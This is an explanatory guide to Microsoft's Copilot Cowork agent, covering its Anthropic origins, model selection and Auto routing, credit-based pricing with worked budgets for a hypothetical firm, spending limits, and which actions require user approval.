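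Ines can easily get around the limit on local files by uploading a file from her laptop or moving it to OneDrive. Encryption is harder to deal with, because companies tend to encrypt the documents that matter most. If the Halden contract is encrypted, Cowork has to prepare the deck without it, and Ines has to add the terms herself.

The rule about deleting applies only to files and folders in OneDrive and SharePoint, where Cowork can still edit files and move them to other folders. It doesn't cover email, which Cowork can delete when it tidies an inbox, or records in other companies' systems. A user who asks Cowork to "clean up" should say exactly what it may remove.

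## Whose technology and models does it run on?

Copilot Cowork originally ran on Anthropic's technology. In March 2026, it used Claude for reasoning and Anthropic's software to let Claude use tools. Microsoft supplied the cloud, the connection to a company's data and the controls. Microsoft has since added many models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a setting called Auto selects the model unless the user picks one.

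### What came from Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork for Mac computers in January 2026 and for Windows in February, according to VentureBeat (2026). Users could give it a job, such as organising files or sending emails, and it would plan and carry out the steps. Investors saw a threat to companies that sell office software, and VentureBeat says the launch helped set off a $285 billion fall in the value of business software shares. By 9 March, the day Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, its shares had fallen more than 14% since Claude Cowork's launch.

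Microsoft said it had worked closely with Anthropic and "integrated the technology behind Claude Cowork". Spataro, its marketing chief, was more specific in an interview with Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, saying that Copilot Cowork used the Claude model and the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork.

A harness is the software around a model. It passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results and limits what the model may do.

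Microsoft also told customers on its Mechanics blog that they would be using "the same platform that powers Claude Cowork". Copilot Cowork's plugin support is consistent with this, since companies can upload plugins they made for Claude Cowork and Microsoft's software converts them.

Microsoft supplied most of what connects the agent to an organisation: the cloud it runs in, Work IQ, the permissions and policies, and the links to the office programs.

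Microsoft has disclosed much less about how the two halves fit together. It doesn't seem to have said whether it has rewritten any of Anthropic's code or what it pays for it. It is also unclear whether Cowork still uses Anthropic's harness in December, now that it also runs OpenAI's models. In *The GitHub Copilot harness is now the Microsoft Copilot harness*, Microsoft (2026) put its own name on a harness in October, but that harness belongs to Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents. Microsoft could move Cowork to that harness, but this doesn't show that it has.

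Most users will never need to know whose technology Copilot Cowork runs on, but it matters to anyone who expects the two Coworks to behave alike because both can run Claude. The same model can find different files, take more or fewer steps and cost a different amount when the software around it differs.

Microsoft and Anthropic are both partners and competitors. VentureBeat reports that a $30 billion deal for computing on Azure was announced in November 2025 and that Microsoft's engineers use Anthropic's coding tool. But Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork to many of the businesses Microsoft wants as Copilot customers. Microsoft has also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, whose models ran all of Copilot at first. Spataro said Microsoft no longer relies on one supplier because "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill".

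### On the user's computer or in the cloud

The two products differed most in where they worked. The table shows them as they stood in March, based on VentureBeat's comparison.

| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Where it worked | On the user's Mac or Windows computer | In Microsoft's cloud |
| What it could reach | Folders the user opened to it, websites, and services with a connector, such as Google Drive, Slack and Salesforce | The user's email, Teams chats, calendar and files in Microsoft 365 |
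| Who controlled its access | Mainly the user | The organisation's administrators, through existing permissions and policies |
| Who could get it | Anyone with a $20-a-month Claude subscription | A limited set of preview customers |

Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork's running in the cloud rather than locally is "a feature, not a bug." He called Claude Cowork "a fantastic tool" but said that, inside a company, it lacked access to business data in the cloud and raised security concerns when many employees used it.

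The security argument is a good one for a large company. If 5,000 employees each decide which folders an AI agent may open, the IT department will struggle to keep track of what the agents can read. A company using Microsoft 365 has usually set most of those permissions already, and Cowork follows them. VentureBeat also expected IT departments to find Copilot Cowork much easier to approve for this reason.

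The argument about data was weaker. Claude Cowork had connectors to several cloud services in March, and by June it could also use a Microsoft 365 connector, which Microsoft included when it compared the cost of the two products. VentureBeat's statement in March that Claude Cowork "simply cannot access" the full range of a user's work data now looks too strong. Microsoft can still argue that Work IQ finds the right material more reliably than a connector does, but a customer would have to test that.

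There is also a reasonable case for working locally. Copilot Cowork can't open files on the user's device, which is inconvenient for a video editor with a huge project folder or a lawyer whose case files are in a specialist program. VentureBeat thought Claude Cowork would suit creative agencies, research teams, some law firms and young companies that had never standardised on Microsoft's software. Working locally can also have a privacy advantage, because a careful user can give a local agent access to a single folder, while Copilot Cowork can search everything in Microsoft 365 that the user is allowed to open. However, the computer has to stay on while a local agent works.

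The two products have since become more alike. Claude Cowork gained access to Microsoft 365, and Copilot Cowork gained browser automation, which runs in Edge on the user's machine. Spataro's statement about not working locally is therefore no longer quite true of Copilot Cowork. Most published comparisons date from the spring, so a firm choosing in December should try the current versions of both. Some firms may well want both, as VentureBeat suggested, using Copilot Cowork for work inside Microsoft 365 and Claude Cowork for the rest.

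### From Claude alone to a choice of models

Cowork ran only on Anthropic's models for most of the preview. *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview in early June that Cowork would also get OpenAI's GPT models. The line-up has changed every month or two since then.

| When | Models added to Cowork | Who could use them at the time |
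|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7, then Claude Opus 4.8 | Frontier users |
| 16 June | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All Cowork customers |
| 16 June | GPT 5.5 | Frontier users |
| By 24 August | The GPT-5.6 family | All Cowork customers |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Copilot customers |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 | Cowork customers |

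The source for the September additions is rquickenden's *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (2026). The table leaves out two models from early October, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) reported their arrival in Copilot as a whole. GPT-6.1 Sol was in Cowork by mid-November, when Microsoft added a faster mode for it.

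At the June release, Microsoft advised customers to use Opus for complex, high-stakes work and Sonnet for drafts and quick lookups. It also offered a mode called Sonnet + Opus Advisor, in which Sonnet does the work and Opus reviews the result for accuracy and completeness. Ines might choose that mode for a deck a customer will see. The review is useful, though two models from the same company may well miss the same mistake. Frontier users could also use GPT 5.5, which Microsoft recommended for longer writing and for citations.

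Microsoft said in June that the finished version of Cowork ran on Anthropic's models. Those models did the planning and writing, but Cowork made and edited images with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, which was already generally available.

OpenAI's share grew quickly over the summer. Microsoft and OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 together for office work, and ilyagrebnov announced it as the "preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot". Cowork, which is part of Copilot, had launched on Claude. It is hard to tell how much this changed Cowork, because Microsoft hasn't published how often Cowork uses each company's models.

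Users don't all see the same list of models, because administrators can turn off individual ones. Some firms have reasons to avoid a particular provider, such as where it processes their data.

### What became of Cowork 1

Microsoft also said in June that its own model, Cowork 1, would come out "in the coming weeks" and do everyday tasks at a substantially lower cost. Agents call their models many times during a task, so a cheaper model could reduce the bill significantly.

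Microsoft described Cowork 1 as "fine-tuned" and "post-trained", both terms for further training an existing model. Microsoft did not say in its announcement whose model it had started from.

On the same day, Microsoft told Axios that it might base a cheaper model for Cowork on DeepSeek V4 or another open-source model (*Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork*, 2026). DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose models other firms can run on their own computers. Microsoft said it had already fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, including changes to reduce bias. Customers would not have to use it, and it would run entirely on Azure, so their data would stay in Microsoft's cloud.

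Microsoft confirmed that it had worked on a DeepSeek model for Cowork, but not that Cowork 1 was that model. The two descriptions are very similar, as both were of low-cost models for Cowork due within weeks. Microsoft's announcement also said that Cowork 1 would include "removing model bias". This is an unusual feature to advertise in a tool for spreadsheets and slides, and it makes more sense if Microsoft expected customers to worry about how a Chinese model handles political subjects. Foley called Cowork 1 a Microsoft-developed model, but a company might also describe a heavily retrained DeepSeek model that way.

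Axios and the announcement were probably about the same project. But Microsoft told Axios that it had not made its final choice and would confirm the choice when the model came out, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have done so.

Cowork 1 does not appear to have come out either. Microsoft's release log, which runs to 24 August, lists it only as "coming soon". In late September, rquickenden still wrote that Microsoft's own models were coming to Copilot. All the models Microsoft added to Cowork in November came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Spataro named only those two companies when he described the models employees can choose manually.

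Microsoft hasn't explained the delay, so any explanation is guesswork. Politics may be one reason. The Next Web's *Microsoft might put China’s DeepSeek inside Copilot to tame its AI bills* pointed out in June that Washington was cracking down on foreign AI just as Microsoft considered a Chinese model. It's also possible that the model wasn't good enough, or that newer models from the usual suppliers made it less necessary.

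Microsoft is still interested in cheaper models of its own. It released several new ones at the Ignite conference in November, according to Dotson (2026) in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. Nadella has promoted the in-house models as a way to cut costs and depend less on the leading AI labs, according to the list of related news in ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork tool is coming to Microsoft Copilot*. Cowork 1 may still appear, perhaps under another name, but any firm that planned its budget around it in June has now waited almost six months.

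### How Auto chooses

Auto is the default setting, and Microsoft recommends it for most work. In June, Microsoft said Auto would use Anthropic's models for visual work such as slides and graphics, and OpenAI's for in-depth research with citations. Cowork 1 would handle everyday tasks once it was ready.

Most customers didn't get that division at first, because GPT 5.5 was open only to Frontier users and Cowork 1 didn't exist yet. Outside Frontier, Auto could choose only between Claude models. If Ines's company had been in Frontier, Auto would probably have sent her deck to Claude and a long report on the food industry to GPT 5.5, whereas outside Frontier both would have gone to Claude.

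The June division is probably out of date, since newer models have been added alongside every model it covered. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a new one. In November, Spataro gave a more general description, saying that Auto picks the models and the amount of effort for a task, "balancing quality, speed, and cost".

In late August, Microsoft began letting users set a model's effort, which is how much work it does on a problem before answering. The levels are Light, Medium, High, Extra High and Max. Medium is usually the default, but this can vary by model, according to DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators. Higher effort takes longer and uses more credits. No level has a fixed price, because the charge depends on the work Cowork does.

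Cowork keeps the level for later tasks. If Ines chooses Max for the Halden deck and forgets to change it back, her next request, even one to tidy the calendar, will also run at Max and use extra credits.

In November Microsoft began letting Auto adjust the effort as well. Auto does this with Microsoft-Decision-1.1, a separate model that does none of the office work. Microsoft had announced the first version on 9 October, and Jaloza (2026) described it in *Microsoft-Decision-1* as a "decision-scoring model". A decision model is given a fixed set of answers and rates each one, as Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move*, whereas an ordinary language model writes its own answer. Software can use the ratings to route a request, check another model's response or guide an agent's next step.

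If Cowork had to look up the date of Ines's meeting and then work out why Halden's usage fell in the spring, the decision model might rate "light", "medium" and "high" effort at each step. "Light" should score highest for the date and "high" for the usage figures. (This example is invented, and Microsoft may use different options.) The model has to be fast because Auto uses it at every step, and Jaloza's post claims that it beats both language models and other decision models on speed and quality. That is Microsoft's claim about its own product and concerns decisions in general, so it doesn't show how often Auto picks the right effort for office work.

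So a Microsoft model did reach Cowork in 2026, but not the one customers had been promised. The model that arrived helps set the level of effort for the other companies' models.

### Splitting a task among several models

Auto can now also divide a large task among subagents, which are agents that each complete one part of a job for another agent and report back. Cowork runs several subagents at the same time, each on the model Auto selects as the best fit for its part, and then combines their results.

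Microsoft gives the example of comparing competitors. A separate subagent can research each one, and the user gets a single brief at the end. With eight competitors, this could save a lot of time because the subagents can work simultaneously.

Splitting a task among subagents should work less well when the parts depend on each other. In Ines's task, the slide on price options needs the usage figures, and the email has to match the finished deck. If one subagent took prices from an old sheet and another used the new one, the slides could show conflicting prices. Cowork might catch this when it puts the parts together, but Ines should check that the numbers match across slides.

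Automatic effort and subagents were both limited to Frontier when Microsoft announced them on 17 November. Spataro's post that day describes Auto as choosing the effort but doesn't mention this limit, so readers could easily think every customer had Auto. Customers outside Frontier can still set the effort by hand.

### What users gain, and what they can't see

The main benefit of Auto is that it chooses the model, so users don't have to follow the AI market. Someone who learned in June when to choose Opus 4.8 and when to choose Sonnet 4.6 would have had to relearn this in September and again in November. Auto can also use a strong model only for the difficult parts of a task, which few people would bother to do by hand.

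They give up some predictability. A request that worked well in October may run on a different model in December, and the new model may write more or lay out a table differently. This matters more for Ines's Monday list of renewals, which her colleagues expect in the same form every week, than for a one-off briefing. If the list leaves out a customer, she may not know whether the data, her instructions or the model has changed.

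According to Microsoft's June instructions, a badge in the Cowork conversation shows which model produced a response. The badge gives only the model's name, so Ines can't tell from it why Auto chose that model or whether another would have done better. Microsoft's screenshot shows subagents running side by side, so users can see that Cowork has split the work. Microsoft didn't explain in the announcement whether users can also see which model did each part.

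Users also don't know how Auto balances quality against speed and cost. Any sensible balance will do for most jobs. But the Halden contract is worth a hundred times more than the one Ines worked on yesterday, and Auto can't easily detect that difference if the two requests look alike. Ines knows the difference, so she has good reason to choose the model and effort herself this time.

Choosing a model manually is also best for recurring work that has to stay consistent. In June, Cowork saved that choice only on the device where the user made it, so someone who picked Opus on a laptop could still be using Auto on their phone.

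## What does a task cost?

Copilot Cowork has a two-part price. An employer pays for a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which costs larger organisations $30 per user per month at list price, and then pays again for each task. Going by Microsoft's estimates, a weekly status update costs about $1 to $3, and a set of documents for a customer meeting about $4 to $7. Large analyses start at about $7, and Microsoft gives no upper limit for them. (All prices are in US dollars.)

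Microsoft charges for Cowork tasks in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each on pay-as-you-go terms. It bills the employer at the end of the month for the credits its staff have used. The licence itself covers Copilot Chat, ready-made agents such as Researcher, and Copilot inside Word, Excel and the other office programs.

Even Chat can now lead to extra charges. Heavy users may reach a limit, and can then either switch to the Auto setting at no extra cost or use credits to continue, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*. Microsoft says most users never reach the limit.

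### What goes into the charge

Microsoft calculates the charge for a task from four inputs. For Ines's deck about Halden Foods, they would be:

- **Model use:** the AI model reads her emails and workbook, then writes the slides and the covering email.
- **Context retrieval:** Work IQ finds the right email thread and works out who the purchasing manager is.
- **Tool calls:** Cowork opens the workbook, creates the PowerPoint file and sends the email.
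- **Runtime:** Microsoft's cloud keeps the agent going until the task is done.

Microsoft gives estimates for typical tasks but doesn't publish a fixed price for a task, according to NPI's *The New Economics of Microsoft Copilot* (2026), a guide from a firm that advises large companies on buying software. So Ines can't look up what a task with 40 emails and eight slides will cost.

AI companies' price lists give a rough idea of how the choice of model and the amount of text affect a task's cost. These companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. According to Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.8 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus therefore cost two-thirds more for the same amount of text.

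Tool calls may add much less to the cost. Developers who connect their own software to Work IQ pay a tenth of a credit per tool call, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*. At that rate, 50 calls would cost five credits, or five cents, though Microsoft may use a different rate inside Cowork.

A bad result can cost as much as a good one. If Ines sends a vague request, gets the wrong deck and asks for another, her company pays for both. Small corrections use credits too, because the model has to run again. This is another reason to put the recipients, format and length in the first message.

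### Light, medium and heavy tasks

Microsoft defined three classes of task based on how customers used Cowork during the preview. The table gives its June estimates and the higher or wider ranges that had replaced them by September.

| Class | What the task involves | Example | Credits, June | Credits, by September | Cost, by September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A few sources, limited reasoning, one output at most | A weekly status update | 70–200 | 100–300 | $1–3 |
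| Medium | Several sources, structured reasoning, two or more outputs | A briefing, a spreadsheet and a presentation for a meeting | 400–600 | 400–700 | $4–7 |
| Heavy | Many sources, deep reasoning, many outputs | An analysis of six months of product usage, with reports | Over 1,500 | Over 700 | Over $7 |

Websites disagree about the price of a light task because both sets of figures are still in circulation. The June ranges come from the first edition of Microsoft's guide to credits, which NPI quotes. According to Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026), Microsoft's July edition raised the minimum for a light task from 70 to 100 credits and lowered the threshold for a heavy one from 1,500 to 700. Millward reported the upper limits of 300 and 700 at the end of September, and Inventive HQ's *Microsoft Copilot Cost Calculator* gives the same three ranges as the later column.

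In June, a task that used 900 credits fell into a gap between medium and heavy. Since July it has counted as heavy, but its price is the same, so the lower threshold doesn't mean that heavy tasks have become cheaper.

Ines's deck is probably a medium task, since Cowork has to combine emails with a workbook and produce both slides and an email. Her Monday list of renewals is probably light. The classes are only for planning, and Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) calls the figures "rough planning estimates". Microsoft charges for the credits a task actually uses.

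Microsoft also offers a spreadsheet for estimating a budget, which uses a single number of credits for each class of task. *How Much Will Microsoft Copilot Cowork Actually Cost?* (Penn, 2026) lists the June figures as 100, 500 and 1,200. The figure for heavy tasks is inconsistent with the guide Microsoft published the same month, in which heavy tasks began at 1,500 credits.

The spreadsheet's figures are also getting old. They are based on Cowork running on Opus 4.8, and an unofficial version for Microsoft's resellers, *Copilot Cowork Estimator*, dates the underlying customer data to 27 May. Microsoft has since added newer models and an effort setting, both of which can change what a task costs.

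A company pays to build an app and then pays every month to keep it running. In guidance available in October, Microsoft estimated that building one in Cowork would take 250 to 1,350 credits, or more for a complicated app. Running a small app like Ines's renewal tracker should take only 10 to 50 credits a month, less than a dollar, but one that a whole business unit relies on could take 3,000 to 5,000.

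### A budget for 100 users

Microsoft's method for estimating a budget is simple multiplication. The firm divides its users into groups that work in similar ways, then makes this calculation for each group and each class of task:

```
monthly cost = users × tasks per user × credits per task × price per credit
```

Adding up the results gives the monthly bill for Cowork.

Suppose Ines's company has 100 Cowork users. The table assumes that light, medium and heavy tasks use 100, 500 and 1,200 credits, as in Microsoft's June spreadsheet, and that each credit costs $0.01, the pay-as-you-go price. The numbers of users and tasks are invented.

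| Group | Users | Light tasks each | Medium tasks each | Heavy tasks each | Credits each | Monthly cost of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 50 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1,800 | $900 |
| Sales and customer service | 30 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5,000 | $1,500 |
| Technical staff | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7,200 | $720 |
| Managers | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3,800 | $380 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | | | **$3,500** |

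Ines is in the sales group. Each month, her eight light tasks use 800 credits, her six medium tasks use 3,000 and her one heavy task uses 1,200. That makes 5,000 credits, or $50. There are 30 people like her.

The licences add $3,000, so the company pays $6,500 a month in total. Cowork costs more than the licences it requires, even though half the staff hardly use it.

If everyone doubles their heavy tasks, the company runs 160 a month instead of 80. The extra 80 use 96,000 credits and cost $960, which raises the Cowork bill by 27% to $4,460 and the total with licences to $7,460. Heavy tasks have this effect even though they made up only 7% of all tasks before the change, so it is worth asking early who will run them.

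A wrong estimate of credits per task can change the bill more. If the company runs the tasks in the table, but light and medium tasks use credits at the top of Microsoft's September ranges, the Cowork bill is $5,700. If all three classes are at the bottom of their ranges, it is $2,740. A finance director who approved $3,500 could get either bill without anyone changing how they work.

In a similar example from NPI, each of 150 users runs four light tasks and two medium ones a month, plus a heavy one every other month. Cowork adds $3,435 a month to the $4,500 spent on licences, an increase of about 75%. The added cost is $23 per user, compared with $35 at Ines's company, mainly because the users in NPI's example run fewer medium and heavy tasks.

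Both examples depend on assumptions that a firm can replace with its own data. It could give Cowork to ten people for a month or two, see how many credits they use, and put those numbers into the formula. Volunteers for a trial will probably use Cowork more than their colleagues would, so multiplying their average by the number of employees could overestimate the firm's total use.

### Paying in advance

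Microsoft's Copilot Credit Pre-Purchase Plan, or P3, gives customers a discount for buying a year's credits in advance. The discount starts at 5% for 300,000 credits and rises to 20% for 300 million, which would cost $3 million at the ordinary price. Unused credits expire at the end of the year. Customers who run out early can buy more or continue on pay-as-you-go terms.

Ines's company would use about 4.2 million credits a year. It could buy 3 million in advance with a 7% discount, paying $27,900 instead of $30,000, and would save $2,100 if it used them all. But if interest fades and the staff use only 2.5 million, the company loses $2,900, because those credits would have cost $25,000 without the plan. With a 7% discount, the plan saves money only if the company uses more than 93% of the credits it buys.

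NPI therefore advises firms to start with pay-as-you-go and commit once they have usage data. That seems right for most firms, since the possible saving is small and Cowork's current prices are less than a year old. Very large customers may save more. NPI says some bundles already bring the price down to $0.008 per credit.

Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount on Azure, and credits count towards that commitment. A firm that is falling short could also buy credits to make up the difference. NPI warns that Microsoft's salespeople can use expected Cowork spending to argue for a bigger commitment next time.

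### Spending limits

An administrator can set a monthly limit on a spending policy for the whole tenant or one group, and can also limit each person's spending within that policy. Both limits are optional, but Microsoft recommends a per-person limit to prevent "runaway spending".

The group limit can cut off people who haven't reached their own limit. Suppose the sales group has 150,000 credits a month and each of its 30 members may use up to 8,000. If 19 of them use their full allowance, the group's credits run out and the other 11 lose access, even if they have barely used Cowork. That could leave Ines without Cowork before her Halden meeting on Thursday.

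People who reach a limit have to wait until the first of the next month, unless an administrator raises the limit at their request. By September, administrators could also choose whether these people see a warning, a way to request more, or nothing, according to Millward.

Microsoft doesn't explain in its June instructions what happens to a half-finished task when the credits run out. Until a firm knows, it would be sensible to leave some credits unused before a big deadline.

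Once a policy reaches the alert threshold, Microsoft emails the administrators weekly until the month ends or someone changes the limit. Microsoft sends them a separate alert when a person has used 70% of their individual allowance.

A Cowork budget may also pay for other Microsoft AI services, because many of them use the same credits. Niiranen (2026), in *Protect your wallet*, counted 14 services that a policy in his own tenant could cover. When an administrator creates a policy, Microsoft preselects an option that covers new services as they appear. Niiranen thinks leaving it on would be reckless. An administrator who turns it off can still add new services later.

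### How users see what they spend

Since the June release, Microsoft has given users two ways to see what they spend. Typing "/cost" in a Cowork conversation shows what that task has used. *How to check your Cowork usage* (Quickenden, 2026), published on 1 October, describes a newer panel called Usage details. The panel shows a user's remaining credits, the date they reset and a chart of daily use, and lets users compare their own use with the organisation's.

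These tools help Ines learn what her usual jobs cost. After three or four renewal decks, she should have a better estimate than Microsoft's table provides. But the tools don't give her a quote for a new kind of job before she starts it.

Administrators get more detail on the Cost Management page, which shows daily credit use for each person and group, and the total for each service. They might use it to find an event-driven task that runs far too often.

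### The delayed change for small firms

Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing automatically on 1 December 2026 for new customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, the version for firms with up to 300 users. The change didn't take effect on that date.

Microsoft originally planned to introduce default usage-based billing for Copilot on 2 November. It moved the date to 1 December and announced a preset limit of 4,000 credits, about $40, per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). On 4 November it postponed the change again, to between January and March 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*). Microsoft said its resellers needed more time to prepare, and promised them at least 30 days to test the system first.

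The plan applies to licences that firms buy through resellers, including extra licences for an existing subscription. Buying a licence would connect an Azure subscription and set up a spending policy, which someone now has to do separately. This makes Cowork easier to start using, as Microsoft says, but a small firm could begin paying for tasks without deciding to. The reseller can prevent this by setting the spending limit to zero.

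With the preset limit of 4,000 credits per person each month, Ines's company of 100 users could spend up to $4,000 a month, more than its $3,500 budget. The 30 people in sales and the ten technical staff all need more credits than that, so they would run out before the end of the month, while most of their colleagues would have plenty left.

Microsoft's example of what 4,000 credits buy looks optimistic. It includes four customer meetings with preparation and follow-up, four inbox clean-ups, four reviews of the sales pipeline, two responses to requests for proposals, and a pitch deck. That is 15 jobs at an average of 267 credits, but Microsoft classes preparing for a customer meeting as a medium task, which usually takes at least 400. The credits might cover the whole list with a cheaper model or very simple meetings, but a small firm shouldn't count on that.

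### Is it cheaper than Claude Cowork?

Microsoft claimed in June that Copilot Cowork was on average 30–40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork. Its own staff ran the comparison that month, making 125 test runs with 12 prompts that involved work data and ranged from light to heavy. Both products used Opus 4.8, and Claude Cowork had its Microsoft 365 connector.

The staff calculated the two costs differently. For Copilot Cowork, they applied rates to the model use, context, tools and runtime recorded in Microsoft's internal logs. For Claude Cowork, they used Anthropic's public API rates, the prices developers pay for tokens, and added connector use.

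Both products in the test used the same model, so Microsoft can't have got its result by choosing a cheaper one. Copilot Cowork may need fewer tokens to find the right emails and files. Microsoft says Work IQ can reduce the tokens needed for finding context and using tools by up to 80%, and a saving of that kind would fit the result.

But 12 prompts is a small sample, and Microsoft chose them. It hasn't published the prompts or the result for each one, so nobody outside the company can check whether a few expensive tasks account for most of the difference. Prompts about work data also favour a product built around Microsoft 365. The result might be different for a researcher who mostly uses websites and files on a laptop.

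Public API rates can also overstate what a task costs the many people who use Claude Cowork through a subscription. Someone who stays within the limits of a $20 plan pays nothing extra for another task. This may become less common, because Anthropic announced in June that it would soon charge by use for its newest models, according to Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

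Microsoft also compared the cost of running prompts, not of getting usable results. Suppose a deck costs $6 with Claude Cowork and $4 with Copilot Cowork. If a user has to ask Copilot Cowork for a second version, the total rises to $8. Microsoft reported no quality scores, so the test doesn't show which product is better value. The comparison also excludes licence fees, so a firm that buys Copilot licences just to get Cowork has to add $30 per user per month.

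Redress Compliance made a very different estimate. It calculated that a year's work for 200 users would cost about $271,000 in Microsoft credits, but only $21,000 to $35,000 if the customer paid Anthropic directly for the tokens. Redress assumed how many tokens each class of task would use rather than measuring it. It also left out everything around the model, such as the agent software, the search through company data and the cloud service that keeps a task running. A customer that paid Anthropic directly would have to build or buy those itself.

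The Redress figures may interest a company with its own software team, but they are of little use for judging Claude Cowork, a finished product. A firm choosing between the two Coworks could best compare them by running ten of its own common tasks in both and recording the cost and the time people spend correcting the results.

### Why Microsoft charges by use

Microsoft has charged fixed subscription fees for its office software for about two decades, so charging by use was a big change. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot and agents, told Axios that testing had ruled out an unlimited plan because some people ran hundreds of tasks a week. At 100 credits each, 200 light tasks a week would cost about $200, while the user's licence costs $30 a month.

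A flat fee high enough to cover that person would be much too high for someone who runs two tasks a month. Lamanna also told AFP that no single licence price makes sense when people's use varies so much. He compared the new system to "filling up your gas tank at the pump".

The comparison works for paying for what you use, but less well for predicting the bill. A driver knows roughly how much fuel the tank holds, while a Cowork user knows the price of a credit but not how many credits the next task will need.

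People who advise Microsoft's customers object mainly to that uncertainty. Gartner's *Copilot Cowork’s Consumption Shift Demands New Governance and Usage Discipline* (2026), published on the day of the release, recommended that organisations limit use before deciding who should have Cowork in the long run. NPI told its readers to prepare for "bill shock".

Credits can add up quickly. In a demonstration at Microsoft's conference in November, Judson Althoff, who runs the company's commercial business, used Copilot to prepare a speech. Copilot researched the subject, built a deck and a spreadsheet, and programmed a 3D demo. Althoff also set up an agent to keep everything current. The work took two hours of his time and about 10,000 credits, or $100, according to Shelton (2026) in *Meter Made*. Shelton calculated that if one in ten people at a firm with 6,000 licences did this every week, the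 firm would pay $3.12 million a year for credits, compared with $2.16 million for the licences.

Althoff's task was bigger than most and went beyond Cowork, so $100 is a poor guide to what an ordinary task costs. He seemed to think $100 was a good price for the time he saved. Shelton agrees that some of this work is worth paying for. But a firm has to guess how many of its employees will start working like Althoff, and how soon.

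With a spending limit, a firm can cap what it pays, but it still can't predict how much work it will get for the money. If Ines's company sets a limit of $3,500 and tasks cost more than expected, the bill is still $3,500, but people may lose access in the third week of the month.

Some customers seem to be getting used to this. Chris Regan, whose firm helps companies use Microsoft's products, told Millward that the shock had subsided since June and that demand for Cowork was growing. Regan isn't neutral, because his firm earns money from explaining the pricing. According to Millward, Nadella said in the autumn that the number of Copilot customers using credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, but that figure covers other services as well as Cowork.

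The rules also change often, which makes planning harder. Microsoft updated its guide to credits four times each in September and October, according to Licensing School. Niiranen found that the guide had grown from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months. Most of the additions concern other products, but firms pay for them with the same credits.

Microsoft expects Cowork tasks to cost less over time, as models get cheaper and the agent gets better at choosing them and at finding information. Shelton doubts this will reduce bills, because cheaper tokens don't help much if each job uses many more of them. He cites a Gartner forecast that the cost of running models for each agent workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as token prices fall. If Gartner is right, a firm that bases its 2027 budget on this year's credits per task will probably set aside too little.

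## What can it do without asking, and what protects the data?

Copilot Cowork can search, read, calculate and draft without asking. It normally asks for approval before it sends an email, posts in Teams or changes a calendar, although users can turn off many of these approval requests for the rest of a conversation. It can find almost anything its user could open, and employers have tools that record what it does. Data loss prevention, the main protection missing in June, was available in Cowork by early November, but it still has gaps.

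### Which actions need approval

Cowork stops to ask before "sensitive" actions. Microsoft calls this stop an action approval and, in the Application card, describes it as Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". Microsoft's lists of sensitive actions vary slightly. The table combines its June documentation with the notice it sent administrators in March, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026).

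| Action | Does Cowork ask first? |
|---|---|
| Searching email, files and chats | Microsoft lists no approval |
| Running a script in the sandbox | Microsoft lists no approval, and the steps may not appear on screen |
| Sending an email or posting in Teams | Yes |
| Scheduling, declining or rescheduling a meeting | Yes |
| Creating a mail rule in Outlook | Yes, with a card that explains exactly what the rule will do |
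| Editing or moving a file | Probably, as some of Microsoft's lists include it |
| Creating a new document | Unclear |
| Deleting an email | Unclear |

The extra detail for mail rules makes sense because a rule keeps acting on new messages after the conversation ends, so a mistake could hide a customer's emails for months.

The most worrying gap in the lists is deleting email, which Microsoft doesn't name among its examples of sensitive actions. Cowork may well ask before deleting anyway, but someone trying an inbox clean-up for the first time could add "show me the list before you delete anything" to the request.

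### What the user sees

When Cowork is ready to email the Halden deck to Tomas and Ruth, Ines gets a dialog with a preview of the message. Cowork shows similar previews for Teams posts and meetings, but only a summary for some other actions. It marks medium-risk and high-risk actions with their risk level. Ines can select "Show parameters" to see the technical details of the pending action.

Clicking "Send" approves only that email. The arrow beside it opens a menu with "Don't ask again", which approves the email and skips later prompts for similar actions in the same conversation. According to Microsoft's user guide, the side panel lists the actions a user has approved this way.

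Microsoft doesn't define "similar" in the guide. Suppose Ines chooses "Don't ask again" for the email to her colleagues, then asks Cowork in the same conversation to follow up on Halden's open complaints. Cowork might treat an email to the customer as a similar action and send it without showing her. She can avoid this by starting a new conversation for the follow-up, because these approvals don't carry over between conversations.

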